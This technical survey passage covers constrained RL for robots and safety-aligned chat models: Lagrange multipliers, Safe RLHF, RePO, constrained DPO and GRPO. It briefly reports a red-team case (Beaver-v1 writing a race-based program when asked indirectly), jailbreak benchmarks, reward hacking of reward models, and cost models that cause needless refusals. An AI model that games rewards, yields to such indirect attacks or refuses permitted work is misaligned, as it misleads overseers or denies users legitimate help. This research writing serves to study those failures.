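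Averaging the weights of the stored networks would give a single policy, but usually not the right one. For example, a network that computes max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) outputs the absolute value of x both when a = 1 and b = −1 and when a = −1 and b = 1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every x. The guarantee for averages depends on a convex-concave structure that neural networks lack. According to *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018), averaging brings no tangible benefit without that structure.

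### A task whose reward is also its cost

To study the oscillation in isolation, Moskovitz and colleagues built a task with two states and two actions. One action leads to the first state and earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to the second state and earns 0. The cost equals the reward and has a limit of 1/2. The task is an extreme version of a common conflict, such as wanting a robot to run as fast as possible without straining its joints.

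Let q be the share of the time the agent takes the rewarded action. Then R = q, C = q and

L = q − λ(q − 1/2) = (1 − λ)q + λ/2

The best reply is q = 1 when λ is below 1 and q = 0 when λ is above 1. Suppose the policy adapts fully after each change in λ, and λ starts at 0.9 with a step size of 0.4. The policy sets q = 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.5, so λ rises by 0.2 to 1.1. The policy then switches to q = 0, and λ falls back to 0.9. This cycle repeats forever, so q averages exactly 1/2 even though it is always either 0 or 1.

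Holding λ at its correct value doesn't help. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 1/2 for every q, the same tie as in the warehouse, so it gives no basis for choosing q = 1/2 over q = 1. Researchers use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that the right weight turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

### Optimistic gradients

The remedy that Moskovitz and colleagues adopted is the optimistic gradient, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the xy game:

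x ← x − η(2y − y_previous) and y ← y + η(2x − x_previous)

This update adds the latest change in the gradient to the ordinary step, guessing that the next change will be similar. When y is rising, the step in x uses a higher, predicted value of y, which bends the path inward. The table continues the example above, again with η = 0.5, and sets the position before the start to (1, 0), the same as the starting position.

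| Step | Plain (x, y) | Squared distance | Optimistic (x, y) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.75, 1.00) | 1.56 | (0.50, 1.00) | 1.25 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.50) | 2.44 | (−0.75, 0.50) | 0.81 |
| 6 | (−1.83, 0.69) | 3.81 | (−0.38, −0.50) | 0.39 |
| 8 | (−2.06, −1.31) | 5.96 | (0.31, −0.25) | 0.16 |
| 10 | (−0.23, −3.04) | 9.31 | (0.16, 0.19) | 0.06 |

Researchers borrowed the optimistic method from online learning, the study of decisions made one after another as data arrive. They used it to stabilize generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the method's last iterate ends up close to a solution in games like xy, while plain gradient steps diverge. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that the method converges exponentially fast, so each additional digit of accuracy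 takes about the same number of steps.

Moskovitz and colleagues proved that if only one player in the xy game is optimistic, the pair still spirals outward, though much more slowly. For small steps, the squared distance grows by a factor of about 1 + η⁴ instead of 1 + η². Changing only the multiplier's update is therefore not enough in this game, though leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone would be convenient.

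The result is narrow because one-sided damping can work if it is strong enough. An optimistic multiplier is the damped multiplier of the cosine problem with κ = η, and PI and PID control allow a larger κ. In the xy game with η = 0.1, raising κ to 0.5 for only one player makes the squared distance shrink by about 4% a step.

The full method, ReLOAD (reinforcement learning with optimistic ascent-descent), makes both players optimistic. When the policy is described by how often it visits each state and action, the last iterate provably converges for any step size below 1/2. The theorem gives no convergence rate for this case, and the paper leaves the neural network case open.

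### What happened in the experiments

In the two-state task with a lookup table, ReLOAD converged but the plain method oscillated. The average of the plain method's policies also converged, as theory predicts. With a small neural network in place of the table, ReLOAD still came close to the solution, with some noise, but averaging the network's weights did not work.

With a neural network, each update uses a fresh batch of experience, so subtracting the previous gradient from the current one mixes a change in the policy with a change in the data. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network, which estimates future reward and cost, and evaluates it and the current network on the same batch. This hardly matters in the two-state task, since every batch covers both states. In a harder task with a simulated arm, the simpler version that reuses old gradients scored 22, compared with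 938 for ReLOAD. ReLOAD also needs a limit on how far each update moves the policy, and without one it failed to converge even in the two-state task.

Catch is a small video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Moskovitz and colleagues assigned a cost of 0.2 to the three leftmost columns and set the limit at 1.0, which allows about one trip to that side per episode. The plain agent alternated between two behaviors. It either caught the ball but exceeded the limit by lingering on the left, or kept to the limit by ignoring balls that fell there. The ReLOAD agent learned to catch the ball within the limit by waiting on the right until the last moment.

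The next tests used the Real-World RL Suite, an existing benchmark of robot tasks with constraints. ReLOAD did best where the limits were hardest to meet. On the hardest setting for a four-legged robot, it scored 652 and exceeded the limit by 6 on average, while three older methods exceeded it by 453 and none scored above 110. ReLOAD did less well elsewhere, and on the suite's walker it trailed one of the older methods in all nine of the easier settings.

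Moskovitz and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had chosen extreme limits for this benchmark to avoid oscillation. The two-state task shows why extreme limits prevent it. With a limit of 0, the cost can never be below the limit, so λ never falls and the policy ends up minimizing cost alone. With a limit of 1, the cost can never exceed the limit, so λ never rises and the policy maximizes reward. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform at the intermediate limits an engineer is likely to want.

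So they assembled five tasks with intermediate limits that do make standard methods oscillate. The score is the reward minus a penalty for any cost above the limit, weighted by a multiplier estimated from those the plain runs learned. "Fixed weight" means training with that estimated multiplier throughout. The last two columns give the average excess over the limit, which is comparable only within a row.

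| Task and limited quantity | Plain | Fixed weight | PID | ReLOAD | Excess, plain | Excess, ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 355 | 357 | 408 | 549 | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| Reaching arm, speed | 437 | 894 | 429 | 938 | 117 | 210 |
| Walker, speed | 196 | 118 | 300 | 321 | 151 | 153 |
| Four-legged robot, joint torque | −255 | −328 | −232 | −137 | 558 | 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 93 | −46 | 40 | 114 | 577 | 521 |

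ReLOAD had the highest score in all five tasks, although its leads on walker speed and on the humanoid are within one standard error. The learned behaviour is perhaps better evidence than the scores. The walker with a height limit learned to move forward on its knees, instead of ending up on its feet or on the ground. The arm learned to move fast while keeping its tip in the target area, whereas the plain agent either stopped inside the area or swung in circles and ignored the target. The fixed-weight results support the warning about scalarization in four of the five tasks. On the humanoid, the fixed weight earned no task reward.

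The last two columns show that ReLOAD exceeded the limit on average in every task, and by more than the plain method did in four of the five. This is a problem for anyone who regards the limit as a requirement. The score obscures it because the penalty for violations can be small. For the arm, an excess of 210 lowered ReLOAD's score by only 24 points. The experiments support the claim that optimistic updates produce a steadier final policy with a better trade-off between reward and cost, but not that this policy meets the limit.

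Oscillation remains a problem. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a separate multiplier for each state, say it is widely recognized even in methods with a single multiplier. In November 2026, *SGPC* still described policies that can drift back out of the safe region as λ falls.

### Faster proofs for simpler policies

Ding and colleagues, working at the same time as the ReLOAD group, supplied the missing convergence rate, at least for simple policies. They proved that an optimistic method's last iterate converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. They also showed that training against a slightly stricter limit can ensure that the final policy doesn't violate the real limit at all.

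Another approach, which Ding and colleagues also analyse, is to pay the policy a small bonus for acting at random. In the two-state task, a bonus of weight τ changes the best reply from a jump to a smooth curve:

q = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

With τ = 0.1, the best q is 0.73 instead of 1 at λ = 0.9, and 0.27 instead of 0 at λ = 1.1. At λ = 1 it is exactly 1/2, which breaks the tie, so each multiplier has one best policy. Lu and colleagues build on this and need fewer assumptions than earlier proofs, but the guaranteed speed is modest, since halving the error can take about 11 times as many policy updates. Their results cover lookup tables and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of given features, but not deep networks.

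### The optimistic method on a language model

In February 2026 the idea reached chat models. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, consider a language model that should earn a high score for helpfulness while its average safety cost stays under a limit. As is usual in RLHF, the objective also subtracts β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, the reference model. For a fixed λ, the best policy then has an explicit form:

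π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, c the cost and π_ref the reference model. The drift penalty breaks ties much as the randomness bonus does, so the correct λ does determine the correct policy here. Training can still oscillate on the way there, because the game remains linear in λ. The method of Li and colleagues computes a predicted policy and a predicted multiplier at each step, then updates the real ones in response to those predictions.

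The main theorem needs three assumptions. Some policy must satisfy every constraint by some margin, rewards and costs must be bounded, and the reference model must give every possible answer a probability of at least p_min. If the probability of each answer can be chosen freely, the last iterate then converges to the saddle point at a linear rate.

A toy example with two answers illustrates the difference. The first answer earns one point and the second earns none, and the model may give the first with a probability of at most 0.3, which is also the reference model's probability. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the plain method oscillated and the optimistic one converged. The step size matters a great deal, however. If both players move at once with step size s, each step near the solution multiplies the squared error, on average, by about

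1 − 0.05s + 0.21s²

The middle term is the damping from the drift penalty, and the last term is the outward push of the spiral. At s = 0.6 the factor is 1.046, so errors grow. When s is below about 0.24, the factor is less than 1 and the plain method would also converge.

The language-model experiment has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, an earlier project on harmless chat models. They trained on about 27,000 prompts and held back another 3,000. They deliberately chose large step sizes that make the plain method unstable. Under these conditions, the optimistic version met the safety limit at competitive reward, while the plain version ended less safe. The charts don't show whether a well-tuned plain multiplier would have done as well. The same proxy reward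 and cost models also scored the answers in the final evaluation, so an unsafe answer that the cost model misjudged would count as safe.

The experiment also falls outside the theorem, which covers neither PPO nor the case where only one player is optimistic. Only the multiplier used the optimistic gradient, while the policy used ordinary PPO. According to the ReLOAD result, one optimistic player is not enough for stability in a game without friction, so any stability here must come at least partly from the drift penalty or PPO's limits on each update.

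For policies with adjustable weights, Li and colleagues prove only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. They also assume that small changes in the weights cause small changes in log-probabilities, and that each update is accurate to within an error ε. The size of the neighbourhood depends on ε divided by p_min, and p_min is extremely small for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its answers) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability of at most 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰, so the bound is useful only if ε is even smaller.

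The proof also treats the network's possible policies as a convex set. The paper assumes that the set of weights is convex, but that doesn't make the set of policies convex, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour.

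## Safe RLHF and a harmfulness limit for a chat model

A developer who wants to limit the harm in a chat model's answers must first train a network to measure it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this in *Safe RLHF*. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine RLHF with a constraint.

RLHF usually asks annotators which answer is better, but for a dangerous request that question mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and each annotator has to decide alone which matters more. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. The annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice,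 once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

### A cost model with a zero point

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model c(x, y) learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. For a pair in which annotators found y₁ more harmful than y₂, training minimizes

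−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss, and the other two set the zero point that comparisons leave open. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. A cost of +2 then means an 88% chance that an annotator would label the answer unsafe, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance.

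When Dai and colleagues used as the cost the output of a safety classifier trained only on labels, the chat model's harmlessness improved much less than when the cost was also trained on comparisons. They attribute the difference to the comparisons, which provide a direction for training.

The cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round of training, 84.5% in the second, and 85.9% in the third. It ranked about three-quarters of pairs correctly by harmfulness.

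### Taking turns

Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

They set d to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the next two, which left a margin.

The language model and the multiplier then take turns. The language model takes a PPO step to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ), in which the two weights always add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 4 the cost counts for 80%. The multiplier's update is

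λ ← λ · exp(αλ(C − d))

where C is a moving average of recent costs. Multiplying rather than adding keeps λ positive. In the first round α was 0.01, so if λ is 1 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ grows by 5% per update. If λ has dropped to 0.1 during a long safe stretch, the same violation raises it by only 0.5%. The penalty therefore returns slowly when the model becomes unsafe again.

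Dai and colleagues plotted λ and the average cost for the first round only. λ fell once the model met the limit, which kept training from continuing to lower the cost at the expense of helpfulness. The plot doesn't show whether λ also settled under the stricter limit.

### From 53% harmful answers to 2%

Training started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Each of the three rounds produced new answers, new labels, new reward and cost models, and a new chat model, named Beaver-v1, v2 and v3 in turn. Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers on the evaluation set as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also rated Beaver-v3 above Alpaca by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

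The training prompts changed between rounds along with the constraint. From the second round on, researchers red-teamed the latest model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then added the successful ones to the training prompts. For example, they found that Beaver-v1 would not judge government officials by race when asked directly, but would write a Python program that did. Beaver-v3 refused to write the program.

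These prompts probably explain part of the improvement, and Dai and colleagues credit them with making the models more harmless. They did not train a version without the new prompts, so the size of that part is unknown. The evaluation set also included 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so some of the test attacks resembled those used in training. The 2.45% figure may therefore be too optimistic for new kinds of attack.

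Comparing Safe RLHF with fixed penalties comes closer to isolating the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models on r − wc with seven weights w, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF on helpfulness and safety combined.

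This is weaker evidence than it looks. With a drift penalty, the correct λ determines the best policy, so a fixed weight of that size should in theory do as well. The right weight may have lain between those tested. The two methods may also have differed in the relative strength of the drift penalty. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ but leaves the drift penalty undivided, so a larger λ also holds the model closer to its starting point. The published formula for the fixed weights has no such division.

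### Harmless on average

Replacing "no answer may be harmful" with "the average cost may be at most zero" weakens the requirement, because safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a model gives four answers with costs of −3, −3, +2 and +2. The average is −0.5, which meets the limit of zero, so the multiplier falls even though half the answers are harmful.

A stricter limit helps only partly, because the cost model's scores have no lower bound. Costs of −10, −10, +2 and +2 average −4, which satisfies even the limit of −3. A chat model can lower its average cost by making safe answers even safer, for instance by adding warnings, without changing the harmful ones.

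Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To show it, they picked training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further on these prompts. Across their runs, the cost model still rated about a third of the 128 answers in each batch as harmful at the end of training.

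Their remedy, RePO, counts only the harmful side of the scale. It replaces the cost with max(c, 0), so a safe answer contributes zero however safe it is. The four costs in the example become 0, 0, 2 and 2, with an average of 1. This average can reach zero only if no answer is harmful, which restores the original requirement. The penalty weight follows

λ ← min(λ + αE[max(c, 0)], λ_max)

Since the added term is never negative, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that λ is therefore no longer a true Lagrange multiplier. The duality results need a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a rectified cost below zero. As long as some answers remain harmful, λ climbs towards its cap. For Alpaca-7B, λ started at 1, with a cap of 15 and α = 0.1, so an average rectified cost of 1 would take it to the cap in 140 updates. After that, RePO penalizes harmful answers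 with a fixed weight.

In each batch, RePO trains on reward alone for the safe answers and on a mix of reward and cost for the harmful ones. Peng and colleagues compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other and uses a balance set by hand. The first three columns of figures come from the Safe RLHF group's first-round reward and cost models. For the last column, GPT-4 judged answers to 518 prompts, most of them from other sources.

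| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model (%) | Safe by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
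| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The Safe RLHF rows show that a model can have a low average cost and still give many harmful answers. With Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 below zero, yet 23% of the answers were harmful. RePO reduced that share to under 9% and also kept more of the reward. However, the Alpaca comparison used Beaver-v1, the product of a single round, so it doesn't show that RePO beats Beaver-v3. The same cost model also guided the training and scored the results. GPT-4, a more independent judge, still found 28% of the best model's answers unsafe.

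### A penalty that acts only on violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the cost model and the multiplier. They argue that a cost model trained on comparisons can classify safe answers as unsafe, because K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as K grows. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge a second safe answer slightly more harmful. With five answers, the second answer's optimal cost is about +0.1, which classifies it as unsafe.

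The example differs from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels every time a pair occurs. Under the published loss, the numbers of comparisons and labels grow at the same rate, and the cost that minimizes the loss for the second answer is −0.45, half the first answer's cost, however many pairs there are.

Experiments also provide evidence against the cost model. Pandit and colleagues found that it reacted to words such as "unethical" even in refusals. They trained a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier on the Safe RLHF data and tested both models on 1,000 answers. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, whereas the classifier missed 8 unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones. The cost model's accuracy was therefore 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured, which suggests that the two groups tested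 or applied it differently. Wrongly flagging safe answers also makes the limit stricter, so this error would explain needless refusals better than harmful answers.

Their second objection is the familiar one that the guarantees for multipliers hold only on average over training. They drop the multiplier and maximize

R(π) − w · max(0, C(π) − d)

with a fixed weight w. This differs from the fixed penalties that Ramirez and colleagues criticized, because it is zero whenever the model meets the limit. In the warehouse, the robot's score becomes 6 + 4p − w · max(0, 4p − 1). It rises until p = 1/4 and then, for any w above 1, falls, so the best policy is exactly the one the owner wants.

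The cosine problem also becomes solvable. For d = 0.5, any w above 1.73 makes x = 0.524 the best choice, so the engineer only needs a large enough weight, not the exact one. A run that starts too close to π/2 still gets stuck there. In the game, this penalty corresponds to an opponent that replies to each policy immediately, with a multiplier of zero if the policy meets the limit and w if it doesn't.

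Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the weight w is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy. The guarantee is loose at practical weights. They used w = 20 and a classifier whose cost runs from 0 to 1, so if rewards went up to 10, the theorem would allow an excess of 0.5, half the cost scale. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy and that the cost model is right.

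Choosing w still takes experiments. With w = 30, all answers stayed in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. In theory, a weight that is too large does no harm, because a model within the limit incurs no penalty. But each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the average cost, and the full penalty applies whenever that estimate exceeds the limit. A multiplier works better here because it can rise gradually and fall again.

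To separate the effects of their two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained one model for each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators judged the models' answers to the team's own prompts and to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of attacks. The figures are percentages.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
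|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Safe RLHF | Penalty on violations | 70.3 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| New classifier | Penalty on violations | 93.6 | 91.5 | 85.5 |

Either change helps alone, and the two together help much more. But the new classifier was trained on 2,500 examples that included many attacks, some of them modelled on JailbreakBench, so part of its advantage comes from the data. The comparison of objectives also depends on how well the multiplier was tuned. In a separate test, many attacks still succeeded when the multiplier varied between 3 and 10, but its highest value was only half the fixed weight of 20, so the test is better evidence about the effect of the penalty's size than about whether the penalty should adapt.

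The new objective also still allows safety compensation, because it penalizes the average cost. If the limit is 0.5, costs of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.45, so they are not penalized. Pandit and colleagues defend this choice by saying that a limit on each answer would make training focus on the single worst violation. That objection does not apply to RePO, which averages the violations rather than taking the largest.

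### Finding λ before training the model

The drift penalty makes it possible to avoid the running game altogether. For a fixed λ, the best policy has the explicit form given earlier, so its value does too:

D(λ) = E_x[β log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d))/β)]]

The opponent's best λ is the one that minimizes D. D is a convex function of one number, and computing it takes only answers from the reference model. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore find λ first and then train the language model once with that λ fixed.

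Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often. One is harmful, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, and the other is safe, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and d = 0, D is smallest at λ = 0.56. The best policy then gives the harmful answer a third of the time, and its average cost is zero. The method finds the right λ without oscillation, but the requirement limits only the average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

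However, nothing corrects λ afterwards, so the model may miss the limit if training ends short of the best policy for that λ. The estimate of D can also be poor. At β = 0.1, a common setting, an answer that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few rare answers can dominate the estimate.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep the multiplier but do without separate reward and cost models in the main training. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model straight to human comparisons. DPO uses the explicit form of the best policy in reverse, to read the reward off the policy's probabilities. Du and colleagues first train a model π_r on the helpfulness comparisons. They then train the final model π on the harmlessness comparisons, with the cost written as

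c(x, y) = (β/λ) · log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The more harmful an answer is, the rarer it becomes in π compared with π_r. The last term cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so this step again doesn't determine the zero point. To update λ, the algorithm needs an outside estimate of the average cost. In the theory, this estimate comes from people who label sampled answers as safe or unsafe. The experiments instead use a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so they still need one of the networks that the method was meant to eliminate.

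Du and colleagues prove that reward and cost approach their ideal values given enough data and rounds. The theorem covers a model picked at random from all rounds, so it has the same weakness as the average-iterate guarantees for robots.

Du and colleagues fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in most of their experiments. GPT-4 rated the λ = 3 version above most rivals, including the one-shot method, but not above Beaver-v3. The λ = 3 version could train on a single GPU, while Beaver-v3 needed eight. The version with an adjustable multiplier started from the λ = 2 model and ran for only 20 steps, during which λ rose and then fell. They report that this greatly improved the results.

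Their own figures make this hard to assess. At the limit they chose, 1.495, the adjustable version has an average cost of 3.0 and a reward of −10.0 in one table. In another table, which uses the same test set and scoring models, the fixed λ = 3 version has a cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.1, better on both counts. The first table also shows that raising the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 raised the average cost from −2.5 to 5.6. One cost model enforced the limit and another measured the result, so the limit an engineer sets may be a poor predictor of the harmfulness someone else measures.

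### Capping the reward

A constraint can also limit the reward itself, as protection against reward hacking. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, start from the observation that a higher score from a reward model goes with better answers only up to a point, and with worse ones beyond it. They combine several reward models, each for one aspect of quality, and cap each average score Rᵢ at the point θᵢ where it stops being a good guide. If the rewards simply add up, the Lagrangian is

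L = Σ Rᵢ − Σ λᵢ(Rᵢ − θᵢ) = Σ (1 − λᵢ)Rᵢ + Σ λᵢθᵢ

A reward model has full weight while λᵢ is zero. Its weight shrinks as λᵢ rises, and above λᵢ = 1 training lowers the score. As in the two-state task, the reward is also the cost, so a plain multiplier can make the policy jump between extremes, though a drift penalty softens the jumps. With a single reward model, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((1 − λ)r/β), so a cap has the same effect as a larger β, except that the developer specifies a score instead of a weight. With several reward models, the caps also change the balance between them.

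Moskovitz and colleagues found that the turning points depend on how strongly the reward models correlate, so a developer can't safely set each cap separately. Constrained training kept the scores within their useful range and improved the final evaluation. The researchers also developed a way to find the caps during a single training run. The search needs a more trustworthy measure of quality than the reward models, but only has to use it often enough to locate the turning points, rather than for every answer in training.

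## Harm and refusal budgets under GRPO

Safe RLHF trains its language model with PPO, which needs a second large network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer should earn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It drops the critic and samples a group of answers to the same prompt, so that the group's average score can serve as the prediction. If the answers score r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of answer i is

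Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. Dividing by the standard deviation, or standardizing, puts every group on the same scale. That is convenient when a reward has no natural unit, but a Lagrange multiplier works by changing the scale.

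### How standardizing cancels the multiplier

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows the problem in a model that answers questions about images. On a harmful prompt, a scoring model gives each answer a probability p that it provides real help with the harm. The reward is 1 − p and the cost is p, so the penalized reward is

r = 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

The limit d would add the same λd to every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. A larger λ stretches the differences between answers by a factor of 1 + λ, but it stretches their standard deviation by the same factor:

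Aᵢ = −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − mean(p)) / ((1 + λ) · std(p)) = −(pᵢ − mean(p)) / std(p)

The table works this out for four answers. The last two columns subtract the mean but do not divide.

| p | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 4 | Advantage, either λ | Undivided, λ = 0 | Undivided, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
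| 0.7 | 0.3 | −2.5 | −1.34 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Raising λ from 0 to 4 makes the push away from harmful answers five times as strong without the division, but has no effect with it. The cancellation is exact here because reward and cost measure the same thing. If the reward measured helpfulness, a larger λ could still change which answers score highest, but not the overall strength of the push.

A multiplier is also powerless when all the answers in a group get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often a group gives any signal when the reward only separates safe answers from unsafe ones. If a share s of the model's answers to a prompt is safe, a group of G answers contains both kinds with probability

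1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

GRPO gets a reward signal from a prompt only when the answers sampled for it receive different rewards. If a prompt gets a safe answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will include a safe one. The model therefore learns least from the prompts where it most needs to improve. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, plain GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's share of harmful answers only from 38% to 33%. Chen and colleagues reached 3% with a method that, among other changes, also trains the model on ready-made safe answers. Han instead selected 120 harmful training prompts for which the starting model's four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones.

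### Standardizing each signal first

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed the more general case, in which reward and cost differ. Their multipliers and the reward's weight λ_R always add up to one. If training first combines the signals into S = λ_R·R − λC and then standardizes S, the advantage is

A = (λ_R·σ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S)·Z_C

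where σ is the standard deviation of a signal within the group and Z is the signal after standardizing it on its own. The weight that acts on the cost is λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ. Since σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them also changes the weight of the reward and of every other constraint.

Suppose λ_R is 0.9, λ is 0.1, and reward and cost are uncorrelated. In a group where the standard deviation is 0.1 for reward and 0.5 for cost, their weights are 0.87 and 0.49. In another group, where the reward's standard deviation is the same but the cost's is only 0.05, the weights are 1.00 and 0.06. The cost's weight is almost nine times as large in the first group, even though λ is the same.

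Girgis and colleagues standardize each signal before weighting it, so that A = λ_R·Z_R − λZ_C and the multiplier keeps its value in every group. They acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, which weights signals by their natural spread. λ can still respond to violations, but the resulting policy may not earn the most reward possible within the limit. Standardizing also gives rare violations more weight. A violation's standardized cost is 3.9 if it is the only one in a group of 16 answers, but 1 if half the answers violate the constraint.

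Plain GRPO has a similar bias across prompts. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation gives a small improvement a weight of 2 on a prompt the model solves half the time. By the same formula, the weight is about 10 on a prompt it solves 1% of the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes the division, which also lets a multiplier change the size of the update.

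Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of operation on a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. The agent had to reach a goal while keeping the rates of lava contact and low battery charge at or below 1% each. When training combined the signals first, both rates fell almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. When it standardized them first, both rates rose towards their limits and the agent got better at its task. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 made the combine-first version avoid lava almost completely.

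In driving, combining the signals first made the constraint too weak rather than too strong. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path from camera images, and required 99% of its plans to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay on the drivable area and 99% to keep to the correct direction of travel. With the combined signal, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model still failed to meet that constraint while the car's progress along the route kept improving. The table shows the results on difficult test scenes. The score, from 0 to 1, combines safety, progress and comfort.

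| Method and type of scene | No at-fault collision (%) | On drivable area (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined first, real | 95.5 | 88.7 | 0.743 |
| Standardized first, real | 95.7 | 92.8 | 0.774 |
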